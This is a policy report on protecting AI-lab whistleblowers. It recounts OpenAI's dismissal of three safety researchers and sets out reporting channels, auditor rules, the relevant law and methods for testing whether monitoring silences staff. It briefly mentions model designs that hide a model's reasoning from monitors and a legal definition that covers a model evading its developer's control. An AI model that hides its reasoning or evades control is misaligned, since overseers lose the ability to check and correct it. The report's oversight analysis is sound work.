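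On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal inquiry into the leak, and its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Security officers examined the three researchers' phones and found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

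About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, this happened two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, considers the timing hypocritical. It is awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't show why the company dismissed the three.

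On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and keep its safety researchers free to talk to the rest of the field. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with the letter about monitoring models and was still committed to outside assessors, but stood by the dismissals.

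### What each side says

The table compares OpenAI's account with the researchers' account. OpenAI's comes mainly from the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers' comes from their letter, interviews and the posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

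| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle information? | They never shared confidential information outside the company and were not The Information's source | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information |
| Was their outside contact allowed? | It was part of their work, and board members and senior executives knew about it | Many researchers work productively with outside safety groups, but the company had not approved Signal |
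| Did disappearing messages matter? | Leaders cited them as a reason, although they are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley | Using Signal was not the only reason |
| Why did the company dismiss them? | Korbak believes it was his warnings about monitoring; Balesni says they put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | It was a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter described, and not their safety concerns |
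| What explanation did they get? | Nothing in writing about what they had mishandled | It generally keeps individual employment matters private |

By their own accounts, OpenAI also gave the three researchers different reasons for firing them. Korbak says the company cited how he had communicated with METR but didn't specify what he had said or when. Balesni says the company told him in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details.

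Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fired the researchers for breaking a rule or for being outspoken. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could reasonably keep even from a friendly auditor. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets, but an employer with a weak case could also say that its evidence was confidential. Both explanations may be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less outspoken.

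The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking. If 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent safety researchers used them with outside contacts, finding them would multiply the odds that someone is the leaker by only 1.5. An employee whom investigators thought 5% likely to be guilty would become about 7% likely. The disappearing-message setting also deletes messages that might have cleared her.

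Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand, and he is an interested party because he lost his job. His account is plausible given the research on chilling effects, but nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff or a count of the concerns they reported before and after the dismissals. OpenAI, which says spirited safety debates happen there every day, is also an interested party.

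### Developments since October

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter contains 11 sets of questions, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers ask what three dismissed researchers shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also ask whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested a reply by 13 November, and none appears to be public.

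The letter also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Better protection against retaliation would not have helped here, because the warning reached the people in charge and they rejected it.

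The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards. The claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not retaliation, so the case is unlikely to decide whether the dismissals were fair. The three researchers don't appear to have sued. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

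On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The agreements limit how assessors can use what staff tell them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The assessors have no access to Slack and can talk only to certain people. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and all three dismissed researchers say the arrangement makes it easy for the company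 to hide things.

An employee with an awkward story now knows that OpenAI may have to confirm it before anyone can publish it, and that executives may try to identify the source. OpenAI can reasonably say that an assessor shouldn't publish gossip as fact, but it does not appear to have published rules on what staff may tell assessors.

### Why masking would not have helped

Pseudonyms and masked records protect people before anyone is under suspicion. The OpenAI inquiry began with a news article. Investigators asked the three researchers by name about their chats with a named outsider, and the evidence that attracted most attention came from the researchers' own phones, so even perfectly pseudonymised server logs would have made no difference.

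An employee under a named investigation needs protections that even excellent privacy software does not guarantee. She needs to know what the allegation is, what the company may search, which rule she may have broken and who will check the decision.

### Reporting channels outside monitored systems

A reporting form that doesn't ask for a name is not anonymous if the employee opens it on a monitored laptop. If a report arrives at 3.10 p.m. and the company's web log shows that only one person visited the form in the previous half hour, the company can be almost certain that she sent it. Screenshots, keystroke logs and software that scans outgoing text could also reveal what she wrote.

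A safer channel would work like this:

1. An outside organisation runs the reporting site, and staff can reach it from a personal phone without a company login.
2. The site gives the reporter a random code. She uses it to come back, read questions and answer them without giving her name.
3. She says where the relevant documents are and doesn't attach copies. A copy could be a canary trap that identifies her.
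4. An investigator with standing permission to read safety records collects the documents, along with enough others to hide which one started the inquiry.
5. The report goes to a board member or committee that doesn't answer to the executives it criticises.

In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees asked AI companies for a "verifiable anonymous process" for raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent organisations, VentureBeat reported. A lab could check whether its reporting channel is anonymous by asking a few volunteers to file harmless practice reports and then asking the security team to identify who filed them.

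The channel can't conceal the identity of someone whose knowledge identifies her. If only three people saw a test result, an executive who reads the report can narrow the source to those three, whatever software the reporter used. Anonymity also wouldn't have protected Balesni, Korbak or Wang, who raised their concerns openly. The channel is most useful to a cautious employee on a large project.

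### Keeping reports out of risk scores

An employee preparing a safety report can look like one preparing to steal information, so a lab can set its monitoring software to ignore some of the activity it would otherwise flag. The simplest exemptions cover visits to the reporting site, messages to regulators and lawyers, and reading the company's own safety policies and test results.

These exemptions should apply to everyone. If the lab instead gave the security team a list of employees whose activity it should ignore, that list would identify the lab's whistleblowers. General exemptions don't reveal who has reported a concern, and they also cover people who are still deciding whether to report one.

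Some staff will still trigger alerts while preparing a report, since a lab can't exempt every file that might matter to one. The office that receives reports could check serious alerts before the security team learns who triggered them, and send any that involve a reporter to an outside reviewer. But people would soon take outside review as a sign that someone had reported, so the office could also send other cases chosen at random. If it sent five reporters' cases and five others each year, an executive who heard that a case had gone to outside review would have only a 50% chance of being right that it involved a reporter.

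A thief could also exploit an exemption for contact with regulators. The software could avoid flagging an employee for writing to a regulator but still check how much data she sends. A regulator investigating a test that the lab hid may need the report and the emails about it, but is very unlikely to need the model's weights. An upload of several hundred gigabytes should therefore trigger an alert wherever it goes.

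Risk-score exemptions would probably have done nothing for the OpenAI researchers, since no public account says that a risk score led investigators to them.

### Written rules on contact with auditors

A clear written rule for how staff deal with auditors might have done more than any other protection to prevent the OpenAI dispute. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and the company says he and his colleagues broke clear policies. If those policies specify who could discuss what with METR, and on which app, OpenAI could quote them without revealing secrets. Korbak also wants companies to write clear rules of this kind.

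Anthropic has partly done this. When it gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October, it said employees should share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, which it thought too likely to leak. This makes sharing the default, so employees need a reason only to withhold something.

But an exception for architectures could cover the very thing that worries safety researchers. The OpenAI researchers were concerned about designs that hide a model's reasoning, and it is hard to explain that concern without saying anything about the design. A lab could solve this by letting staff describe the effect on safety to any approved auditor, while naming one or two auditors who may also see the design. A rule might look like this:

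| Information | Example | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Test results, incidents, failures of monitoring | Any approved auditor |
| Effects of a secret design | How much of a model's reasoning people can still read | Any approved auditor |
| The design itself | Architecture, training code | Named auditors, on a secure company system |
| Suspected danger or lawbreaking | Evidence that managers hid a test | Regulators and the employee's own lawyer, without the company's approval |

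California may make "approved auditor" easier to define. In September it passed laws creating frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The rule also has to cover private messaging apps. Banning them outright would leave a permanent company record of every frank message to an auditor, so staff would send fewer frank messages. If disappearing messages are allowed, nobody can later show whether they contained a secret. One compromise is an encrypted channel that keeps a copy of each message with an outside custodian, who opens it only when an independent reviewer approves a specific request.

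Staff who are unsure what the rule allows should get an answer within a day or so, and the rule should call for a warning after an honest mistake. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Staff could rely on that more easily if the company gave examples of what it forgives.

A rule that requires approval for every conversation with an auditor can also silence staff, because managers will learn who wants to talk and about what. Auditors should be able to choose whom they interview, including some people at random, so that taking part doesn't mark anyone as a critic.

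### Separating leak inquiries from complaints

After a leak about a safety problem, investigators will naturally suspect the people who complained about it, because those people knew the facts and had a motive. In the OpenAI case, the article was about a design that revealed less of a model's thinking, and the researchers had been arguing against such designs, so some suspicion of them was to be expected.

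Treating safety complaints as evidence in leak investigations makes every future complaint riskier. A lab should keep its complaint files away from leak investigators and bar the investigators from treating criticism as grounds for suspicion. They can still ask who opened or copied the leaked document and who was in contact with the reporter who received it. If the answers point to a critic, the case against her will rest on the same kind of evidence as a case against anyone else.

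Safety complaints and leak inquiries have to be handled separately. The office that hears a complaint about a suppressed test shouldn't also decide whether the complainant broke document rules, because she would then have to admit breaking them to that office in order to report the problem. Executives criticised in the complaint should have no say in the leak inquiry.

Personal phones need a stricter rule, because they also hold conversations with lawyers, doctors and other colleagues who have complained. If a lab has specific evidence about one chat, an outside lawyer could look at that chat with the employee present and pass on only messages that contain company secrets. The lab should put the request in writing and say what happens if the employee refuses.

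In a small team, these barriers protect quiet critics better than well-known ones, because investigators who haven't seen a complaint file can still know who has been arguing with the chief scientist on Slack.

### Independent review before dismissal

Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always find another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues campaign for stronger protection and treat the case as part of a pattern, but they accept that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation.

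A lab could have an outsider examine the evidence before it dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. The reviewer might be a retired judge whom the company and elected staff representatives choose together. She would ask:

- Has the employee seen the allegation in writing and had a chance to answer it?
- Did a written rule clearly forbid what she did?
- What did the company do to other people who did the same thing?
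- Would it have chosen a lighter penalty if she had never complained?

The last question matters because an employer can use a real breach as a pretext for too harsh a penalty. Leopold Aschenbrenner says someone told him that OpenAI was firing him, instead of just warning him, because of his security memo. OpenAI disputes this.

Comparisons with other staff can provide strong evidence of retaliation. Suppose a leak inquiry finds that 12 people used disappearing messages with outsiders, and three of them had criticised a model. If the lab dismisses only those three, the chance that a random choice of three people would have picked them is 1 in 220. The reviewer would still have to check whether the three had done something worse, such as sharing a design document. OpenAI's security team interviewed others too, but the company has not said how many of them used Signal or what happened to them.

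An independent review would also have given OpenAI a way to defend itself. The company says it prefers to keep employment matters private, but a reviewer could have read the confidential evidence and published one sentence on whether it supported dismissal. That would have protected OpenAI's secrets and been more convincing than the company's own assurance.

The review needs an independent reviewer. A law firm that depends on the lab for work may tend to agree with it, and a panel that hears only the lab's evidence may approve a bad case in good faith. Staff should help choose the reviewer, and the lab shouldn't be able to remove the reviewer during a case. The lab can also avoid the review by making a critic's job unpleasant until they resign, so the reviewer should also hear complaints about demotions and lost access.

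Lau and colleagues report that in September California passed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which prohibits employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire staff. The act stops a lab from dismissing someone purely on a risk score, but the lab might still comply if a manager approves the software's recommendation without much thought.

### Could a thief claim these protections?

Security teams are right to worry that an employee who has stolen from the lab and expects to be caught could file a safety report, then claim that any investigation is retaliation. The protections should cover only the report and the steps needed to make it, so someone who reports a hidden test and also sells training code is still liable for selling the code.

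The lab can also suspend a suspect's account at once, preserve the evidence and keep paying her while a reviewer considers the case. If three suspected thieves a year claimed protection, each earning $1 million a year, and each review took ten working days, the lab would spend about $120,000 on their salaries during the reviews. That is very little for a company whose secrets may be worth billions. An honest employee whom the lab had wrongly suspected would also be paid during her review.

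The material an employee took will often show why she took it. A safety report needs the test result, the messages about it and perhaps the name of whoever hid it. No safety concern would explain the files that Linwei Ding took from Google, and an independent reviewer could have determined this in an afternoon.

The difficult case is an employee with a real concern who gives a journalist or an outside researcher more than they need. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who says that no law he knows of protects disclosures to private safety groups, and that the law probably shouldn't. He has a point, since an outside group may have poor security and no duty to keep secrets. But the 2024 letter asked companies not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed. A lab could agree to this when the information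 is evidence of serious danger, as long as the employee first used a working internal channel or had good reason to distrust it, and left out technical secrets where she could.

### What the law protects

Most whistleblower law restricts how an employer may treat someone after they report a concern, but does much less to limit how closely the employer may monitor them beforehand.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it limit monitoring? |
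|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only indirectly, by requiring large developers to offer an anonymous channel |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Partly: it protects the reporting channel and the reporter's identity |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | No, it addresses retaliation |
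| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | No, it addresses retaliation |

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through one of several kinds of incident, such as a model evading its developer's control.

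Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates. The act doesn't specify how to make the channel anonymous. A company that logs visits to its reporting page could claim to comply, though an employee could argue that a channel that identifies its users isn't anonymous.

Nolan thinks the OpenAI researchers probably don't qualify for legal protection. She is probably right about their contact with outside groups, since SB 53 doesn't cover a conversation with METR. But all three say they also raised concerns inside the company, and the act can protect reports to managers. They would have to show that the danger they reported met the act's high standard and that reporting it contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would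 have dismissed them anyway. No court has considered this.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity is a good reason for a lab to exempt those messages from its risk scores. It doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, which include many of the dangers that worry AI researchers.

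The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes further, protecting people who report breaches internally or to an authority. It also protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when earlier reports got no proper response or the public is in imminent danger. If a worker shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm from her employer, the employer has to prove that it acted on other, justified grounds.

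The directive requires employers to keep unauthorised staff out of the reporting channel and to protect any information that could identify who reported. Letting a security team look up who visited the reporting site would probably break this rule. The directive also protects reporters from liability for how they obtained their information, unless they committed a separate crime in doing so. A lab in Dublin could therefore record that an engineer opened another team's test results, but it would struggle to punish her for opening them if she needed them for a protected report.

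Since November 2025 the European Commission has also run an encrypted site where people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. All of this helps a researcher in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco, who would struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. Its safety chapter gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who give authorities information about serious risks. The same chapter expects companies to defend against insider threats, but it doesn't say what to do when this conflicts with protecting whistleblowers.

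The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of the gaps in American law. It would protect current and former staff and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. As introduced, the bill protects reports to regulators, Congress and supervisors, so it would not have covered conversations with METR either.

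Congress could also weaken state protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House proposal would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. One of the proposal's sponsors hoped for a floor vote in December. Its effect on SB 53's whistleblower rules is unclear, so a lab that builds its programme around the legal minimum may have to rebuild it.

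### What labs publish about whistleblowing

AI companies began to publish more about whistleblowing after a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That October it published its Raising Concerns Policy, in which it tells staff that they may make disclosures protected by law and prohibits retaliation against them.

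Anthropic made narrower commitments the same month in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. It promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and to let them take a complaint to the board if it was about the official in charge. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

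The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven companies in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Companies may have published more since then, partly because SB 53 now requires large developers to have an internal process for raising concerns.

Publishing a policy lets outsiders see what a company has promised, but they may not be able to tell whether it kept the promise. That is the case in OpenAI's dispute with three safety researchers, whom it dismissed a year after it led the 2025 comparison on openness. Staff could judge a policy better if the company also disclosed who can see the reporting site's logs, whether leak investigators can read complaints, and how many people it dismissed within a year after they raised a concern.

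## Testing whether monitoring suppresses reports

To test whether its monitoring silences people, a lab has to look for dangers that employees noticed but didn't report. Figures on dismissals can't show this because they cover only people who spoke up. No AI lab appears to have published a test of this kind. The best methods come from hospitals, a garment manufacturer and companies with whistleblowing hotlines.

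### Why a count of reports is ambiguous

If a lab installs monitoring software and safety reports fall from 120 to 90 the next year, staff may be more afraid to report, or there may be fewer problems. A rise could mean more danger or more trust.

Researchers studying medication errors in American hospitals ran into this problem in the early 1990s. They expected well-led nursing teams to make fewer errors, but those teams had higher recorded error rates, even after the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were. An observer who had not seen the results then spent a few days with each team. Some teams discussed mistakes openly and others hid them, so the better teams probably had higher recorded rates because they reported more of their errors.

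Company hotlines show a similar pattern. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US public companies. They summarised an earlier version in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies that used their systems one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. This is only a correlation, and good management could explain both the higher reporting and the fewer lawsuits. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that many reports mean a badly run company.

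A lab can't learn much by comparing its reporting rate with those of other companies. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 4,052 organisations that use the company's reporting software. The median was 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, but the middle half ranged from 0.71 to 4.36. Organisations that also counted emails and conversations with managers had a median of 2.36, against 1.06 for those that counted only web and phone reports. A lab could therefore appear to double its reporting rate by changing what it counts. Nearly half of the reports were about workplace conduct, such as harassment, so a lab should count reports of AI dangers separately.

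### Five measures to read together

A lab can learn more by tracking several measures from before the monitoring starts.

| Measure | If staff become more afraid | If there are fewer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | Falls | Falls |
| Share of reports made anonymously | Usually rises | Little change |
| Days from noticing a problem to reporting it | Usually rises | Little change |
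| Share of known problems that went unreported | Rises | Little change |
| Willingness to report, in a confidential survey | Falls | Little change |

The second and third measures can mislead. Anonymous reports made up 55% of the total at the median organisation in NAVEX's data. If staff come to believe that the security team can trace the anonymous channel, they may abandon it before other channels, and the anonymous share will fall even as fear grows. Delays can be measured only for problems that someone eventually reports, so if hesitant employees stop reporting altogether, the average delay can fall.

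NAVEX also measures reporting delay from the date of the incident, and its median is eight days. A lab should measure the delay from the day the employee noticed the problem. Otherwise, an engineer who discovers in June that someone hid a test in March, and reports it the next day, would appear to have waited about three months.

The fourth and most direct measure is for auditors to look for problems themselves, then find out whether staff already knew about them and whether anyone had reported them. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), offers a partial model. Investigators took known cases of patients harmed by hospital care and checked whether the hospitals had recorded them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals had not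 recorded 49% of the 266 harms, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%.

In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, which was a more common explanation than fear. In 18%, recording it was not standard practice. AI labs may have a similar problem. AIWI's *AI Companies*, from a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that many of the current and former lab insiders it interviewed didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. A lab that finds unreported problems should ask staff why they didn't report them before it blames monitoring. It should also promise not to punish people for admitting that they knew about the problems.

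For the fifth measure, a lab can use scales that psychologists have already validated. The standard scale for psychological safety has seven statements about a team, including one on whether members can raise difficult problems. The Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50) has 50 statements, including some on whether managers treat people fairly after an accident and whether workers trust the safety system. It was designed for physical accidents, so a lab would have to adapt the wording and check that the new version still works.

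Neither scale includes questions about surveillance. An engineer may trust her own team and still fear the people who read the access logs. The survey should therefore also include a few questions about this, such as whether respondents would report a hidden test result and whether they think the company could trace an anonymous report.

### Asking about silence without exposing people

A lab might punish staff who admit in a survey that they kept quiet about a danger, so an outside survey body should collect the answers and give the lab only totals. Staff should answer on personal phones, not monitored laptops.

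Randomised response gives further protection. In the classic version, each person secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2 whatever the truth, and otherwise answers honestly. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the die, but the survey body can estimate how many did and subtract them.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, cite evidence that respondents in randomized-response surveys often refuse to give the sensitive answer when the die roll requires it. If everyone refuses, every "yes" is genuine and the people who gave it lose their protection. Boudreau and colleagues recommend "hard garbling", in which the survey software changes some answers itself.

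Suppose 1,000 lab employees answer the question "In the past year, did you notice a safety problem and decide not to report it?" The software leaves every "yes" alone and changes each "no" to "yes" with a 20% probability. It records 272 yeses. The true share is

(recorded share − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = (0.272 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.09

About 90 people kept quiet. If an executive obtained the records and saw a "yes" next to Lopez's name, there would be only a 33% chance (90 ÷ 272) that she had really answered yes. Changing half of the noes to yeses would lower this to about 17% but roughly double the random error in the estimate.

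At 20%, that error is about 3 percentage points either way. The software can cut it to less than 1 point by choosing exactly 200 people in advance and recording "yes" for them whatever they answer. It should choose them from the whole company, because if it fixed the number at two in every team, a manager who saw three yeses would know at least one was real.

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling in phone surveys of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. When interviewers asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment by their supervisor and 9.9% reported threats. Garbling raised reports of physical harassment by 290% and reports of threats by 45%. Spending longer building rapport, or not recording which team people worked in, had no statistically significant effect.

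The experiment is good evidence that deniability can lead people to give answers they would otherwise withhold, though it studied harassment in a very different workplace. The researchers also assumed that nobody invented complaints. A lab can't be sure of that, because deniability also protects people who exaggerate.

Hard garbling requires more trust than a die does, because staff have to believe the software changes answers. AI researchers may want to inspect the code, and the survey body should let them.

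### Comparing teams in a staged rollout

Even good measures can't show that monitoring caused a change if the lab also launched a controversial model that year. A staged rollout deals with much of this problem:

1. The lab records the five measures for at least six months before it changes anything.
2. It pairs teams that do similar work and have similar reporting rates, and randomly assigns one of each pair to start first.
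3. It begins monitoring the first group and keeps existing protections, such as access limits, in both.
4. It compares how the measures change in the two groups, then extends monitoring to the second.

A controversial launch would affect both groups, so it shouldn't create much of a difference between them.

The main difficulty is that reports are rare. If two groups of 1,500 people normally make 4 reports per 100 staff a year, and monitoring cuts reporting by 25% in one group, the lab would expect 45 reports from that group and 60 from the other. When reports arrive independently, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about √(60 + 45) ≈ 10. The gap of 15 is about 1.5 standard deviations, and the usual 5% test requires 1.96. Those one-year counts would be consistent with anything from a 49% fall in reporting to a 10% rise.

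To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power), the lab would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (60 + 45) ÷ (60 − 45)² ≈ 3.7 years

where 0.84 is the extra margin that 80% power requires. Lower reporting rates make the wait much longer.

| Normal reports per 100 staff a year | Yearly reports expected, unmonitored and monitored | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 and 45 | 3.7 |
| 1.65, the NAVEX median | 25 and 19 | 8.9 |
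| 0.4, if a tenth of the reports in the first row concern AI dangers | 6 and 4.5 | 37 |

A lab could detect a 50% fall from 4 reports per 100 in only about nine months, but it could easily miss a moderate decline.

These figures are optimistic because reports aren't independent. One bad launch might produce ten complaints from the same team. If such clusters doubled the variance, the figure in the first row would rise to 7.3 years. Someone in an unmonitored team may also stop writing frankly to a monitored colleague, which would reduce reporting in both groups and hide part of the effect.

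Few security teams would leave half the company unmonitored for four years, and a thief who learned which half it was could exploit that. A lab could instead monitor everyone and vary the safeguards, for instance by showing analysts real names for one group of staff and pseudonyms for the other. This would test the privacy measures directly, but the difference in reporting between the groups would probably be smaller than the effect of monitoring itself, so it would take even longer to detect.

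Surveys give quicker answers, but people may not do what they say they would. If 900 people in each group replied and about two-thirds normally said they would report a hidden test, the lab could use a single survey to detect a fall of about six percentage points. If teammates answer alike, the fall would have to be somewhat larger to be detected.

### Pooling results across labs

If four labs of this size ran the same experiment, together they could detect the 25% fall in about 11 months. Labs start with different reporting rates, so each would compare its own two groups, and an outside body would combine the differences. That body would need only the number of staff and reports in each group, so labs would not have to disclose anything about their models or detection methods.

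The labs would have to agree on what counts as a report and when to start counting, and their monitoring programmes would have to be fairly similar. If one lab reads every message and another only logs file access, the average could hide serious harm at the first. The practical obstacles seem manageable, since NAVEX already combines figures from thousands of organisations, but rival labs may not want to learn whose staff are most frightened.

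### What an outside auditor should inspect

A lab has reasons to prefer a favourable result, so someone independent should check both the test and the monitoring programme. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the information auditors need into four kinds. It covers auditors who report to a lab's board, but the division also suits outside auditors.

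| Kind of information | What to inspect | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Who controls the security team, the reporting office and their budgets | One executive controls both |
| Procedural | Monitoring rules and what the lab told staff | The software collects more than staff know |
| Operational | Report files, staff interviews, later careers of people who reported | Reporters leave or lose promotions unusually often |
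| Technical | Software settings, search logs, records of unmasking decisions | Analysts can see who visited the reporting site |

The later careers matter because retaliation can be mild. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey of AI insiders expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, rather than dismissal. A former insider also told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. An auditor could check for such notifications in an afternoon, and a lab could turn them off the same day.

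Auditors can also compare a company's commitments with its case files. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policy commits the company to an outcome within 90 days and lets staff go to regulators if it misses its deadlines. OpenAI said its policy sets no specific timelines. An auditor can check the 90-day commitment by reading the dates on a random sample of cases, but would have no deadline to check at OpenAI.

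The auditor should extract records herself where possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. That level is not yet feasible, so even a clean audit leaves some doubt. The paper recommends periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture, with extra reviews after major changes. For a monitoring programme, the dismissal of a prominent critic or the introduction of a tool that reads messages should trigger an extra review.

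Giving an auditor detection rules and access logs creates another way for them to leak. A lab can reduce the risk by letting only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

### What a lab could publish

Outcome figures are rarer than published policies. None of the six AI companies that AIWI rated, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published outcome figures. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies cited by AIWI, however, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

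Each year, a lab could publish company-wide figures for all five measures, the share of reporters who left within a year, and the categories of data it collects about staff. None of this would help someone steal model weights. The lab should withhold the thresholds that trigger alerts, the share of simulated thieves its software misses, and the names of teams not yet monitored. An auditor can check those and publish a short opinion.

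The lab should publish all five measures together. If it published only the number of reports, it would have a reason to discourage reports if the public read a high number as a sign of danger, or to solicit trivial ones if the public read it as a sign of trust. Before a rollout, the lab should also give the auditor a written plan that says which measures it will compare and when. Otherwise it could wait for the results and announce whichever measure looked best.
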